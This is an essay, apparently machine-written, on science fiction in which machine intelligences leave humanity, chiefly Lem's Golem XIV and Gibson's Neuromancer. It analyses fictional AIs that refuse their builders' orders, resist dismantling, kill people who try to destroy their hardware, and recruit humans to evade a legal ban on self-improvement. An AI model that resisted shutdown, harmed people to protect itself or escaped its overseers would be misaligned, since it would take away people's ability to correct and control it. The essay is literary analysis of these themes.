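# Machine intelligences that leave humanity in late twentieth-century science fiction, and the terms on which they go

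## What it means for a machine to leave, and which stories are about it

Science fiction has had thinking machines since the nineteenth century, and in most of the well-known stories they either serve people or turn on them. Between the early 1970s and 2000, a smaller number of writers imagined machines that leave human society, in novels, stories and television episodes. Some of these machines stop answering people, while others settle on the Moon, spread into computer networks, or pass into a form of existence that people cannot follow. Stanisław Lem, William Gibson, Rudy Rucker, Dan Simmons, Vernor Vinge and Iain M. Banks all wrote such stories, but they disagree about nearly every aspect of the departure, including who decides on it.

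Separation means a lasting parting of machine intelligences from human society that both sides survive. Its terms are what each side gives, gets and promises when they part, and what happens if one breaks a promise. Most of these machines are superintelligences, which far exceed the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. That makes terms awkward, because humans usually want a guarantee more than the machines do but are less able to enforce one.

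### The older stories and Good's argument

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) has three chapters called the "Book of the Machines", in which a writer in Butler's invented country argues that machines improve far faster than living things and that it would be safer to stop them early. His countrymen agree and ban machinery. Butler had already suggested in an 1863 article that machines might one day replace humans as the dominant species. He describes humans banning machines or being displaced by them, but not the two living apart.

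A machine cannot leave humanity while it still needs people to build its successors. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into science fiction from a Slavonic word for forced labour, have this problem. They are artificial servants who rise up and kill most of humanity, and in doing so lose the secret of making more robots. They are dying out until two of them develop love and the capacity to reproduce.

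The British mathematician I. J. Good removed that dependence, at least in theory. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought this followed "unquestionably", which is too strong, because the definition doesn't guarantee that each machine finds the next improvement as easy as the last. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he added, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates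 the Concept of the Technological Singularity* identifies this paper as the origin of the idea of a singularity, the point at which minds greater than human ones make the future unpredictable to humans. Stories of separation start from a machine that doesn't meet Good's condition and has aims other than conquest.

Few novelists of the 1960s imagined a machine leaving humanity. Much of their computer fiction came out of the Cold War and is about computers that command weapons. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the American, Soviet and Chinese war computers link up, kill everyone on Earth except five people, and keep those five alive to torture them. No government in such a story can safely let its machine go, because the machine controls the missiles and the other side has a similar machine.

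### Three tests

A story is about separation if it passes three tests:

- Independence: the machines can act without humans, which includes keeping themselves running.
- Choice: the machines leave, and they do so by their own decision or by one they share with humans.
- Survival: both humans and machines are still there after the parting.

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) shows why the definition has to include leaving, because its machine rules humanity instead. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) summarizes the plot. The scientist Charles Forbin builds Colossus to respond automatically to any nuclear attack on the United States of North America. The Soviet Union then announces a similar computer, Guardian. The computers link themselves into one machine despite attempts by Forbin's team to stop or slow them, and its control of the world's nuclear arsenal puts it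 in charge of world policy. Colossus has saboteurs executed, destroys Los Angeles, and keeps Forbin under virtual house arrest as its spokesman, predicting that he will come to love it.

Colossus acts without human permission, and most of humanity survives its rise, but it never leaves. Its independence is also limited, since in the second book Forbin's circle uses instructions from Martians to strip it of its memory. The only separation anyone attempts is between the machines themselves. In the film version, as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus the Forbin Project* recounts, the two governments agree to cut the link between the computers, and the machines punish them with a nuclear exchange, killing people, until they restore it.

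Strange Horizons points out that the film's Colossus takes power to do what its builders wanted, which was to prevent war. Humans start wars, so a machine with that task has to control them, and leaving them alone would mean failing to carry out its instructions. Jones eventually softened the arrangement. At the end of the third novel, in Dellinger's account, Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves, but they don't get to decide when that is. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* calls the first book the best of the three and finds that the sequels dilute its warning.

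Machines that must keep serving people also fail the choice test. Isaac Asimov's early robots obey Three Laws that put human safety and human orders ahead of the robot's own existence, so they cannot choose to stop serving. Jack Williamson took the idea to its extreme in "With Folded Hands" (1947). His robots exist to guard people from harm, so they forbid anything even slightly risky. People cannot escape by going into space, because the robots intend to protect them there too. These robots stay with humanity, though it is hard to say whether they serve people or rule them.

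The survival test excludes *R.U.R.*, because hardly any humans are left for the robots to separate from. It also excludes stories that open in a machine world long after the last human has died, because machines that inherit the world need no terms with humans.

### The robot separatists

The website Gizmodo published a list of stories about artificial intelligences that leave humanity behind, and Anders and Krell treat such stories as a distinct category in *Robot Separatists*. They exclude robot uprisings, which they say belong on a separate list, and stories in which all the organic beings are already dead. These exclusions match the choice and survival tests fairly well.

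Anders and Krell apply the first criterion loosely. The list includes Rucker's robots, who win their home on the Moon by revolt, and the Geth of the *Mass Effect* video games, who win theirs in a war that drives their makers off the planet. Anders and Krell seem to judge a story by how it ends, which is sensible because plenty of human countries also began with a revolt. A violent start doesn't disqualify a story here either, so long as the machines then go their own way and people survive.

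Other entries don't meet the three tests. The machines in James P. Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) descend from a spaceship that crashed on Saturn's moon Titan, and they have built a civilisation there without ever meeting a human, so they have nobody to leave. At the end of the film *I, Robot*, people ship the robots off to Lake Michigan, so the robots don't choose to go. Lem's *The Cyberiad* comes closer to meeting them. It takes place in a mock-medieval world of robots where one human turns up, which shows that humanity survives but not how humans and robots came to live apart. The comic *Futurama* episode "Fear of a Bot Planet", in which human-hating robots have a planet to themselves, does fit. Its robots are no cleverer than its people, so separation doesn't require superintelligence, but the question of who can hold whom to a bargain is much less interesting without it.

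### Two hard cases

Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), falls silent at the end of the book, and a reader who knows the later stories may take this for a departure. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places him among the computers that wake up by accident. His owners on the Moon kept adding tasks and equipment until he became conscious, and the technician Mannie named him. Mike joins the lunar colonists' revolt against Earth, runs their secret communications, and wins the first battle by shutting off the air in the Warden's stronghold. Earth's ships bomb the computer complex late in the war. Afterwards Mike still works as a computer and answers typed questions correctly, but he never speaks again.

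Mannie considers several explanations for Mike's silence. The bombs may have cut off so many outlying parts that Mike fell below the number he needs for consciousness, but repair crews have long since restored them and he hasn't woken. Decentralising his functions before the raid may have killed him. He may be too hurt and frightened to respond, though Mannie rejects this because Mike was never afraid. On bad nights, Mannie wonders whether Mike is wandering in search of hardware, or stuck inside the machine and looking for a way out. In the end he admits that he doesn't know. Bernardo (2022), in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress by Robert A. Heinlein*, is nearly as careful, and writes that the raid "apparently" destroyed Mike's consciousness.

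On the evidence Heinlein supplies, Mike's silence is not a case of separation. Nothing in the ending shows that he decided to stop talking, and the bombing raid is enough to explain his silence. He also seems to have had no motive to leave, since in Bernardo's reading he only ever wanted fun and companionship, and he got both from the people he stopped talking to. Leaving would have been hard as well, because he depends on human technicians for every part of his body. His silence would be a withdrawal only if he were still conscious and refusing to answer. Mannie has no way to check this, because a machine that has left and one that has died can both look like a working computer that no longer talks.

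Brian Aldiss's "Neanderthal Planet", collected in *Intangibles S.A*, the Spanish edition of his 1969 *Intangibles Inc. and Other Stories*, presents the opposite puzzle, because its machines behave like conquerors for almost the whole story and then leave. (Author Wars' *Neanderthal Planet*, a bibliographic listing, dates the story to 1960, so its date of first publication is unsettled.) After a catastrophe the characters call Nuclear Week, small and very fast automata run what remains of the world. They keep just under 20,000 human survivors in a zoo near New York, where the humans look after the lions and camels. A writer named Anderson escapes, hides for seven days among obsolete humanlike robots on a rubbish dump, and wakes up in front of the Tenth Dominant, the machine that commands the eastern seaboard.

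The Dominant doesn't want to punish Anderson. The automata have found a way into new realms of energy, but of the first 890 craft they sent, only six came back. The Dominant suspects that habits the machines inherited from their human makers caused the failure. A subordinate machine, for instance, has taken to calling itself Euler when an identification number would do. The Dominant questions Anderson about a science fiction story he once wrote, in which settlers on another planet slide back into Neanderthals. It takes from his answers the idea that a species can shed its original nature only by leaving the place where that nature formed. Then it asks what would become of humanity if the machines left it alone on Earth. Anderson covers his face to hide his triumph and replies that people would manage. About five days later, the humans notice that the automata are disappearing without a word.

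While the zoo lasts, the machines dominate people, and keeping them on a reserve doesn't count as separation. "Neanderthal Planet" qualifies from its last pages onward, when the machines, who don't need people, decide for themselves to go, and humanity survives to herd pigs through the empty buildings. The machines' survival is less certain than Anderson assumes, given what happened to the other 884 craft, but they set out alive and by choice, and nothing in the story indicates that they perished. Unlike most later stories, it also has a human who talks the machines into leaving. Anderson had overheard that they wished to be rid of their human inheritance, and he steered the conversation towards it. His wife gives him the credit, though he says he only gave them a push.

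### Five kinds of parting

Aldiss's ending combines withdrawal, in which the machine ends contact unilaterally, with transcendence, in which it passes into a form of existence that humans cannot enter or understand. Lem's *Golem XIV* is the main case of withdrawal, and Vinge and Banks wrote the fullest versions of transcendence.

In the other kinds of departure, humans can still reach the machines. In a partition, machines and humans live in different places, as with Rucker's robots on the Moon. In a secession, the machines become politically independent but go on dealing with humans, as does the TechnoCore, the civilisation of artificial intelligences in Simmons's *Hyperion*. A release removes the legal or built-in limits that keep a machine in human service. It often comes before one of the other kinds, but a freed machine may also stay.

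### Six questions for every story

Labels of this sort say little about how good or bad a parting is for the people in it. Six questions get closer.

1. Who decides? In "Neanderthal Planet" the machines do, after a nudge.
2. Where do the machines go? A distant realm and a computer network in everyone's house create very different neighbours.
3. What does each side give? Aldiss's machines give up the Earth, which sounds generous until the Dominant remarks that humans have nearly exhausted its resources. The humans give a few answers about a short story.
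4. What contact remains? Anderson and his wife have none, and no address to write to.
5. Who enforces the terms? Colossus enforces its own with missiles, which is why nobody would call them terms.
6. What follows a breach? If the automata came back, Anderson could do nothing about it.

The table answers these questions for the main works. Its entries on Rucker's boppers (his name for the robots) and the TechnoCore draw partly on Anders and Krell, and those on Gibson draw partly on the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. The table includes Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" and Banks's *Excession* as limiting cases, because their machines gain or already have the freedom to leave but mostly stay.

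| Work and kind | Who decides | Where they go | What each side gives | Contact afterwards | Who enforces | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lem, *Golem XIV* (1973/1981): withdrawal | The machine | Into silence | Lectures beforehand; nothing agreed | None | Nobody | No promise to break |
| Asimov, "The Bicentennial Man" (1976): release | A robot asks, a court grants | Nowhere; he stays among people | He offers his savings; he gets legal freedom | Full | Courts and lawmakers | Abuse of the robot leads to a new law |
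| Rucker, *Software* (1982) and *Wetware* (1988): partition | The boppers, by revolt | The Moon | Boppers get the Moon, people keep Earth | Travel and some trade | Distance and lack of air | Boppers breed hybrids on Earth; humans release a mould that destroys chips |
| Gibson, *Neuromancer* (1984): release | The machine, through people it hires | Cyberspace | Pay for the humans, freedom for the machine | A farewell, then little | Police for artificial intelligences, who fail | The machine kills the police who intervene |
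| Simmons, *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990): secession | The machines | Hidden networks across human space | Advice and instant travel, for secret use of human brains | Constant, through an adviser in government | Nobody, until humans act | Humans destroy the travel network |
| Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992): transcendence | Each mind that rises | The outer region of the galaxy | Occasional deals; nothing owed | Brief | Physical limits on thought nearer the centre | A hostile mind overruns inhabited worlds |
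| Roger MacBride Allen, *Caliban* trilogy (1993–1996): release, then partition | A robot designer and a government | An island, later a city of their own | Labour, for freedom from the duty to obey | Work and trade | The government | Runaways risk destruction |
| Banks, *Excession* (1996): mostly staying | Each machine Mind | Most stay; a few ships go off alone | Minds run the society; humans give company | Constant | The opinion of other Minds | Shunning |
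| Ken MacLeod, *The Cassini Division* (1998): partition | Uploaded minds that broke away | Jupiter | Nothing agreed | Hostile signals | An armed human force | Comets aimed at Jupiter |
| Banks, *Look to Windward* (2000): transcendence | Minds free of their makers' biases | The Sublime, beyond the material world | Nothing | None | Nobody | No promise to break |

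## Breaking off contact without an agreement: Lem's Golem XIV

Golem XIV is a computer that the American military builds to plan its wars. It refuses the job, lectures to scientists for some years, and then stops answering. Nobody negotiates its departure, and it makes no enforceable promise. In *Imaginary Magnitude* (translated into English by Marc E. Heine), Lem presents the story as a scholarly book from 2047, with a foreword by a scientist named Irving T. Creve and an afterword by Richard Popp. Lem liked this form at the time, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lem, Stanisław* places the story among his works on the border between fiction and treatise, which include a volume of reviews of books that don't exist. The form suits the subject because readers get Golem's lectures and the testimony of people who knew it, but never its private thoughts.

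Lem wrote the story in two stages. According to Bereś (2015), in *Potwór z Massachusetts* ("The Monster from Massachusetts"), the 1973 version contained Creve's foreword, Golem's first lecture, a publisher's note and a leaflet of instructions for visitors. The expanded 1981 edition added the later lecture and the afterword, which tells of the departure. In the 1973 version, therefore, only Honest Annie falls silent, and Golem is still talking.

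### A strategist that loses interest in war

Creve's foreword is a mock history of computing. In the 1980s a General Eagleton proposes a single machine that would weigh military, economic and political data and keep the United States permanently ahead of all others. The government sets up a board in 1986 and gives it $19 billion for its first year. Soon after 2000 the engineers stop building each model by hand and let programs evolve overnight on the federal computer network, which produces sixty-five generations in about a decade.

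The builders can see that a machine this clever might argue with its orders, so they build the national interest, the principles of the Constitution and obedience to the President into its structure instead of teaching it ethics the way people learn it. These principles are meant to work like the human sexual urge, which nobody can abolish by deciding to. A Professor Patch objects that a computer may still cross the "axiological threshold" (axiology is the theory of value) and question every principle its builders have put into it. He adds that if it cannot oppose a command directly, it can do so indirectly. Officials ridicule him, and the public prefers a best-seller which predicts that the strategist will enslave humanity, perhaps by a secret agreement with a Russian computer. That prediction, which is more or less the plot of *Colossus*, turns out to be mistaken in Lem's story.

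For a while the tests seem to prove Patch wrong too. In 2019 an institute in Illinois produces a computer of "unimpeachable morals" that resists every attempt to subvert it, and in 2020 Golem VI commands the manoeuvres of the Atlantic alliance and beats a staff of West Point's best graduates. The Pentagon isn't satisfied and orders better models. Golem XII, serving as chief of staff during a crisis in Patagonia, measures a general's intelligence and refuses to work with him. It then insults three members of a Senate commission, and its owners take it apart. Golem XIII never leaves the factory. Golem XIV takes nearly two years to build, and at a meeting with officers and experts it announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's military supremacy or in America's position in the world. It doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it.

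The board's last hope is a more powerful machine of a new design, Honest Annie, whose second name is short for "annihilator". After nine months of the normal education, Annie cuts itself off from the outside world and stops responding. The authorities suspect its builders of sabotage. Someone in the Pentagon sends a detachment to demolish both machines, but the guards refuse to allow it. After a two-year inquiry, the court concludes that what happened was the natural result of evolving an intelligence, not a hostile act. One witness explains that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. By then the programme has cost $276 billion, and both machines go to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on perpetual loan.

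In *Golem XIV*, one American institution lends the machines to another as equipment. This loan is the closest thing to a treaty in the book, and the machines aren't parties to it.

### Conversation on Golem's terms

The leaflet for visitors, reproduced on Lem's official website as *Instructions (for persons participating for the first time in conversations with GOLEM)*, shows that Golem controls its sessions at MIT. MIT sets the theme in consultation with Golem, which knows who will attend, at least four weeks ahead, or eight if foreigners are coming. Golem may then change the programme, ignore questions, or end the session without explanation, and MIT accepts no responsibility if it does. Visitors apply to a moderator for permission to speak. The leaflet advises them to bring a written outline, since Golem either ignores illogical remarks or points out the mistake. It also suggests that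 newcomers listen before they speak, though they may disregard this at their own risk.

*Projekt Golem XXV* (Wojewoda, 2025), an essay on what people expect from thinking machines, recounts that Golem assesses its guests' intelligence as they talk and sends some of them out of the room, mostly politicians and military commanders. It praises one promising young scientist by telling him that he'll make a computer. The leaflet for visitors says that Golem has no interest in hurting anyone.

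Even the guests who stay get very little of Golem's attention. Golem thinks more than a million times faster than a person, so it can compose an hour's speech in a few seconds, store it, and play it back slowly while it works on something else. Indicators above the moderator's seat show how much power it is drawing and what fraction of it is attending to the discussion, usually between a tenth and a hundredth. It has ninety outlets and may be working with several research groups at once.

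The exchange between the two sides is clear enough, though neither has promised it. The people supply a building, some protection and at least several dozen kilowatts of electricity, and in return Golem gives lectures and some help with research. MIT could in principle cut off the power, but it couldn't check whether Golem was keeping to any bargain more complicated than attending sessions, because Golem has rebuilt itself repeatedly and its hosts no longer fully understand how it is made. Golem can enforce the arrangement by refusing to talk, and the leaflet warns that it may stop at any session.

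### Nine minutes

Golem does break off contact for good, and Popp reports this in the afterword but cannot explain it. The only physical trace is nine minutes of raised power use, which is poor evidence of anything. According to the leaflet for visitors, the power indicator revealed little, because a sudden change usually meant that Golem was switching to other work, and because the dials measured physical processes, not thoughts. Even with years of experience, Golem's hosts can learn only that it is busy from their instruments when they most need to know what it is doing.

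Scandal had once made the rebellious computers more popular than anything else on television, but the public soon forgets about the machine because it says and does nothing.

On the balance of the evidence, Golem's withdrawal counts as a separation, and the case is stronger than it was for Heinlein's computer Mike. No attack or breakdown accounts for Golem's silence, and Honest Annie had set a precedent. Golem had also talked about moving on in its forty-third lecture, "About Myself", which the abstract of *The Massachusetts Monster*, an essay on the novel, describes as a farewell. None of this proves that Golem survived. Lem.pl introduces the book with the phrase "inexplicable departure", which could also describe an attempt that went wrong.

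### Why a machine like this should be harmless

Lem's story contains an argument, which Creve's history and Golem's conduct make between them:

1. A strategist good enough to beat every opponent must be able to reprogram itself.
2. A mind that can reprogram itself can question any value its builders gave it.
3. A mind that outgrows its task loses interest in the task.
4. Golem has outgrown war and politics, so it seeks no power over people and is no danger to them.

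Creve argues that self-programming is necessary by comparing insects with humans. Insects follow instincts they can't revise, as early computers followed their programs. Humans have to learn how to behave, and those who can learn can also change their behavior. The argument is plausible for a strategist, because an opponent will study a fixed program until he finds a move it can't answer. But Golem VI already commands an alliance and still obeys. The trouble begins only when the Pentagon, afraid of a Soviet machine it has no evidence exists, plans to keep replacing its strategists with cleverer ones.

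Patch's claim about values is weaker than it looks, because he says only that a machine *may* question everything, and it could question a value without giving it up. People can ask why they love their children and go on loving them. A mind that rewrites itself also needs a standard for deciding what to change, and it starts with the one it already has, so a truly loyal machine would have a reason to stay loyal. Lem's builders were relying on something like this. They turn out to be wrong, but the novel doesn't show that their failure was inevitable.

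The loss of interest raises a similar difficulty. Owczarek (2019), in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* ("Reason Liberated"), describes Golem as pure reason, free of emotion and of any desire for power, with knowledge as its only goal. But a goal is also a value, and if Golem can question every value and discard obedience and patriotism, it is unclear why its curiosity survives. Perhaps Lem thought curiosity belonged to intelligence as such, while loyalty was something the Pentagon had added. He needs some such assumption, because a machine that kept ambition and discarded curiosity would treat humanity very differently. Golem XII, Golem XIV and, presumably, Annie all lose interest in war, but they come from one programme, so they are weak evidence about minds in general.

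Golem does at least have a reason for not wanting to govern. In Wojewoda's account, it reasons that if a machine disabled nuclear weapons, people would invent other weapons, such as one that damages the genes of the enemy's descendants. The machine could prevent that only by blocking biological engineering, and with it the hope of new medicines and better crops. Eventually it would have to close every laboratory and patrol the world's cellars for secret experiments. Golem turns down this kind of job, which Colossus accepted, because it sees that the work would never end.

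### The Hussites

A machine that doesn't want power may still be harmful, and Popp's afterword describes a possible case. A group known as the "Hussites" tries to destroy the machines, but their attacks fail and they keep having accidents. The accidents become more serious as the group persists, until four members die.

Because the accidents get worse each time the attackers return, they look like a defence rather than bad luck, one that uses as little force as it can and adds more when that isn't enough. If so, the machine showed some restraint, since it could presumably have started with a fatal accident, but it also killed four people. A mind without ambition can still be dangerous, because a machine that only wants to think needs hardware to do it and has a motive to stop anyone who tries to blow that hardware up.

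The accidents are also a very bad way to communicate a rule. A government that wants to be left alone marks its border and says what will happen to intruders, but the Hussites receive no such warning, and those who take the first few mishaps for chance have no reason to stop. If there is a term here (leave the machines alone and they will leave you alone), the Hussites have to infer it from the accidents.

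A machine that is indifferent to people could still harm them if they were in its way. Palm (2023), in *GOLEMA XIV prognoza rozwoju ludzkiej cywilizacji a typologia osobliwości technologicznych*, a study of Golem's forecast for humanity, interprets Golem as aiming at separatism and finds it no direct threat to intelligent life on Earth. This holds only if the means Golem uses to raise its intelligence and leave the universe do not destroy human civilisation. Golem's lack of interest in people does not guarantee that it will meet this condition.

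Palm also notices that Golem doesn't expect every superior mind to behave as it does. In its first lecture Golem tells a fable about a traveller at a fork in the road, who will lose his head if he goes one way and his life if he goes the other. Losing one's head means letting a higher mind run things. That mind could give people the fruits of its knowledge but not the knowledge itself, which wouldn't fit into their heads, and they would remain under guardianship like children who never grow up. Losing one's life means rebuilding the human mind until it is no longer human. Palm points out that Golem treats these as exclusive when they could be combined, for instance if a higher mind helped people to catch up with it. More importantly, the fable weakens the argument for harmlessness. If some machines would stay and become guardians, Golem's departure is evidence only about Golem, and a government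 that built a hundred such minds couldn't be sure what any of them would do.

Wojewoda draws the more reassuring lesson that humanity has little to fear from machines seizing power, though it has much to fear from people who use artificial intelligence against other people, for example to get more work out of employees. Lem's plot only partly fits this view. The Pentagon does try to use a machine against other people, but it fails because the machine won't cooperate. Wojewoda's warning applies best to a machine like Golem VI, which could command an army but was not yet intelligent enough to refuse.

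### Why growing more intelligent ends the conversation

In the forty-third lecture, Golem says it will stop lecturing because intelligence grows in stages, and each stage cuts a mind off from minds at lower stages. Boredom might also explain why it stops.

In Owczarek's account of the novel's hierarchy of minds, human reason is at the bottom, Golem is in the middle and Honest Annie is above it, probably with other minds higher still that Golem can't detect. Barriers separate these zones, and a mind can cross them only upwards. The zones differ in how a mind gets its energy. Annie can release energy simply by thinking, while Golem, Owczarek notes, depends on an outside supply until near the end of the novel. Electricity is the one thing Golem needs from its hosts at MIT, so when it reaches Annie's level and departs, they lose the only leverage they had.

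A mind can improve within its zone until it reaches the limit of what its construction allows. To go further, it has to become something else. Golem regards the computer at MIT as a temporary lodging and itself as a mind always moving in search of a better carrier. Palm stresses how uncertain the next step is, because Golem would have to reach the higher level and remain the same being. Golem's furthest ambition is to get outside the universe so that it can understand the whole of it.

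A comic piece elsewhere in *Imaginary Magnitude*, a sample from an encyclopedia of the future, quantifies the gap between minds. Its entry on "metalangs" describes languages so dense that one word means as much as a human paragraph. A speaker must understand a long definition before replacing it with a single word, so no human can learn a word whose definition takes more than a lifetime to understand. One sentence in the third metalang, the one Golem chiefly uses, would take about 135 years to say in ordinary language. Golem has discovered eighteen levels above it and calculated that there are five more it can't enter. In principle people could translate everything Golem says, but they wouldn't live long enough to finish that sentence.

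This explains why people can't follow a higher mind, but it doesn't quite explain why a higher mind can't talk to them at their level. Golem does so throughout the book by putting on a personality and slowing its speech, which takes perhaps a hundredth of its attention. It could have left an even smaller share behind to keep answering people. One possibility is that a mind can still imitate a person from one level up but not from two. That would fit Annie's silence and Golem's failure to reach an understanding with Annie, which Wojewoda attributes to the two machines' different algorithms. The other possibility is that Annie could answer and doesn't care to. People can't tell these apart from below. The difference would matter to anyone at MIT who wanted Golem back, since they might conceivably regain its interest, but that would help only if it could still speak to them.

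Owczarek and Palm disagree about whether this amounts to a singularity. Owczarek treats Golem as an example of one because it is a machine superintelligence that has escaped human control and become unknowable. Palm distinguishes three versions of the idea: a future that lesser minds can't predict, a merged human and machine intelligence that fills the universe, and a superintelligence that threatens human existence. Palm suggests that Golem's history may fit none of them, although the version about prediction is open to interpretation. The afterword supports Palm's reading, because the public forgets Golem's departure. If a singularity makes the human future unpredictable, then either Golem didn't produce one or the singularity left with it.

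### How much of this Lem believed

In a note on the novel, Lem writes that Golem's opinions are generally his own, magnified and delivered with more pathos. He shares its view that humans came about by accident. He also claims as his own the thesis that individual creatures serve only to amplify the genetic code, and says he published it three years before Richard Dawkins. He rejects Golem's contempt for human emotions and for principles drawn from the Gospels, and he never seriously advocated that people should abandon their humanity to become more intelligent. He writes that readers should take Golem's parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek".

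*The Book No One Read* (2014), an essay in Nautilus by the science writer Lee Billings, takes the opposite view of the passage where Golem predicts that people will save themselves by casting off what is human in them. Billings thinks Lem is speaking for himself there, at his most hopeful, and calls the conclusion "inescapable". He has some support in *Summa Technologiae*, Lem's non-fiction book of the 1960s, which argues that a civilisation overwhelmed by its own knowledge will have to hand over to more powerful minds. But predicting that people will do something isn't the same as urging them to, and Lem's own account of what he was urging is more reliable than Billings's.

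His remark about the departure matters more here. Lem doesn't list the harmlessness of superior minds among the opinions he shares with Golem, so the story shouldn't count as his forecast that they will leave us in peace. It works very well as satire about a government that spends $276 billion on a weapon and gets a philosopher. For the satire to work, the machine must refuse to fight without turning on its owners, since otherwise the book would repeat the plot of *Colossus*.

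### A politer departure

The machines in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) say goodbye. Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, buys an operating system that names itself Samantha, and the two fall in love. She grows quickly. She admits that she is talking to 8,316 others while she talks to him, and is in love with 641 of them. The operating systems work together on a way to run without material hardware, and soon afterwards they all leave.

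Samantha's explanation resembles Golem's account of the zones. She compares her life with Theodore to a book that she loves but now reads so slowly that the words have drifted far apart, and she lives in the spaces between them. Golem is indifferent to people, but Samantha still loves the man she leaves, so a machine can withdraw from people it cares about if it grows until their company is too slow.

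Samantha's goodbye is kind and gives Theodore the reason that Popp never gets, but it sets no terms. Customers who bought a companion have no say in the decision and can't keep a copy. Samantha doesn't promise to return or to stay away, and she can't tell Theodore where she is going, only that he should come and find her if he ever gets there. He goes to see his friend Amy, whose operating system has also left, and they sit on the roof and look out over the city.

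## Removing the limits that keep a machine in service: Gibson, Asimov and Allen

Nobody had to free Samantha or Golem. The film shows nothing that would stop Samantha from leaving, and the loyalty that the Pentagon built into Golem's line gave way on its own. Other fictional machines begin under limits that hold, and they cannot leave until somebody releases them by removing those limits.

Laws, owners, passwords and police limit a machine from outside its mind, so it may want to leave and be unable to. Other limits are values built into the mind, which make the machine obey. Lifting an outside limit leaves the machine's aims unchanged, while rewriting its values changes what it is willing to do.

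Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) shows how little a machine gains when people remove the external limits on it but leave its values unchanged. Andrew Martin, a household robot, earns money from his wood carvings and offers it all to his owner in exchange for freedom. A court grants it, and his owner gives him one last order, to do as he pleases. But Andrew's brain still makes him obey people. When two young men later stop him on the road, order him to undress, and discuss having him take himself apart, he can't refuse. His owner's grandson drives them off, and the family campaigns for a law against giving robots harmful orders. The law passes, but it only restricts the orders people may give, and Andrew must still obey them. He never leaves humanity, and spends the rest of his long life trying to become legally human.

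### A mind in two halves

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), artificial intelligences work for companies, and one even has limited Swiss citizenship, but the law forbids them to make themselves smarter. This is more or less a ban on Good's intelligence explosion. The Turing Registry, an agency with its own police, enforces the ban. The Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind, explains that Turing will wipe any machine that starts working out how to improve itself, and that every artificial intelligence has the equivalent of a shotgun wired to its forehead. He finds the citizenship funny because it covers only the machine's thoughts, while a company owns its hardware and original software.

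Gibson's Wintermute is a machine in Berne owned by the Tessier-Ashpools, a rich family who take turns being frozen in a villa on the space station Freeside. They have a second machine, Neuromancer, in Rio de Janeiro. Wintermute plans and acts, while Neuromancer has a settled personality and can preserve those of the dead. Marie-France Tessier, who commissioned them, imagined machines making the family's decisions, and she built into Wintermute a need to join with Neuromancer. Her husband disliked the plan and killed her. Wintermute wants its freedom because she designed it to, though it admits to the hacker Case that it doesn't know why.

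Wintermute faces other obstacles besides the police. By design, it can't know the password that would unite it with Neuromancer, and a person has to speak the password aloud to a terminal in the villa. Neuromancer also has strong software defences and doesn't want to merge. It traps Case in a simulated world with his murdered girlfriend, Linda Lee, and urges him to stay there. He refuses and goes on with the job, so the merger frees Wintermute against Neuromancer's wishes.

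### What the hired humans get

Wintermute can't speak the word or walk into the villa, so it hires people who can. Case needs the work because he can no longer connect to cyberspace, the shared virtual space of the world's computer networks. A former employer damaged his nervous system after he stole from them. Wintermute's agent, Armitage, pays for the repair in advance, but the surgeons also leave sacs of slowly dissolving poison in Case's body. The poison will cripple him again unless he finishes the job and gets the antidote.

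Wintermute gives the other members of the team whatever will motivate them. Molly, a mercenary with implanted blades, works for wages. The Rastafarians of an orbital colony called Zion hear a voice that plays them dub music, and their elders take it for a prophecy and lend a ship and a pilot. The Dixie Flatline asks to be erased when the job is over. Wintermute treats Armitage worst. It created him by building a new personality over what was left of a soldier named Corto, and when that personality fails, Wintermute jams open the hatch of his lifeboat and lets him die.

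Case and the machine each have a hold on the other until someone speaks the password. Afterwards, Case has nothing left to withhold, yet the merged mind keeps its word. It flushes the poison from his blood and pays him, Molly and the Zionites. This is weak evidence about freed machines in general, because these promises take it almost no effort to keep, and a promise to leave a planet alone might be much harder.

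The rest of humanity has no part in this. The only people in the book who speak for it are three Turing agents, who arrest Case on Freeside for conspiring to augment an artificial intelligence. One of them tells him that he has no care for his species, and compares the job to the pacts with demons that people used to dream about. Wintermute kills all three with machines it controls on the station. Lady 3Jane, the only member of the family awake in the villa, gives up the password after Molly and Case pressure her. Case argues that nothing will ever change if she refuses, but admits he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins.

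So a few criminals and an heiress decide to lift a limit that protects everyone. The agent has the better argument, though it doesn't help her. The group can consent to the risks they take themselves, but they can hardly consent for the billions of people who use the network that the new mind is about to occupy.

### What the merged mind does with its freedom

Some time later the new mind appears to Case on a screen in his hotel room and tells him that it is now the whole of cyberspace. He asks whether it runs the world, and it answers, "Things aren't different. Things are things." It talks to its own kind, and has already found one of them in old recordings of unrecognised transmissions from the Alpha Centauri system. Then it leaves him to his life. On a later job he glimpses Neuromancer in the distance of cyberspace, standing with Linda Lee and a copy of Case that the mind has apparently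 kept without his consent.

So far, the outcome looks like Golem's, except that after leaving human service the machine still occupies the network that humans use. Its lack of interest in them is therefore rather important.

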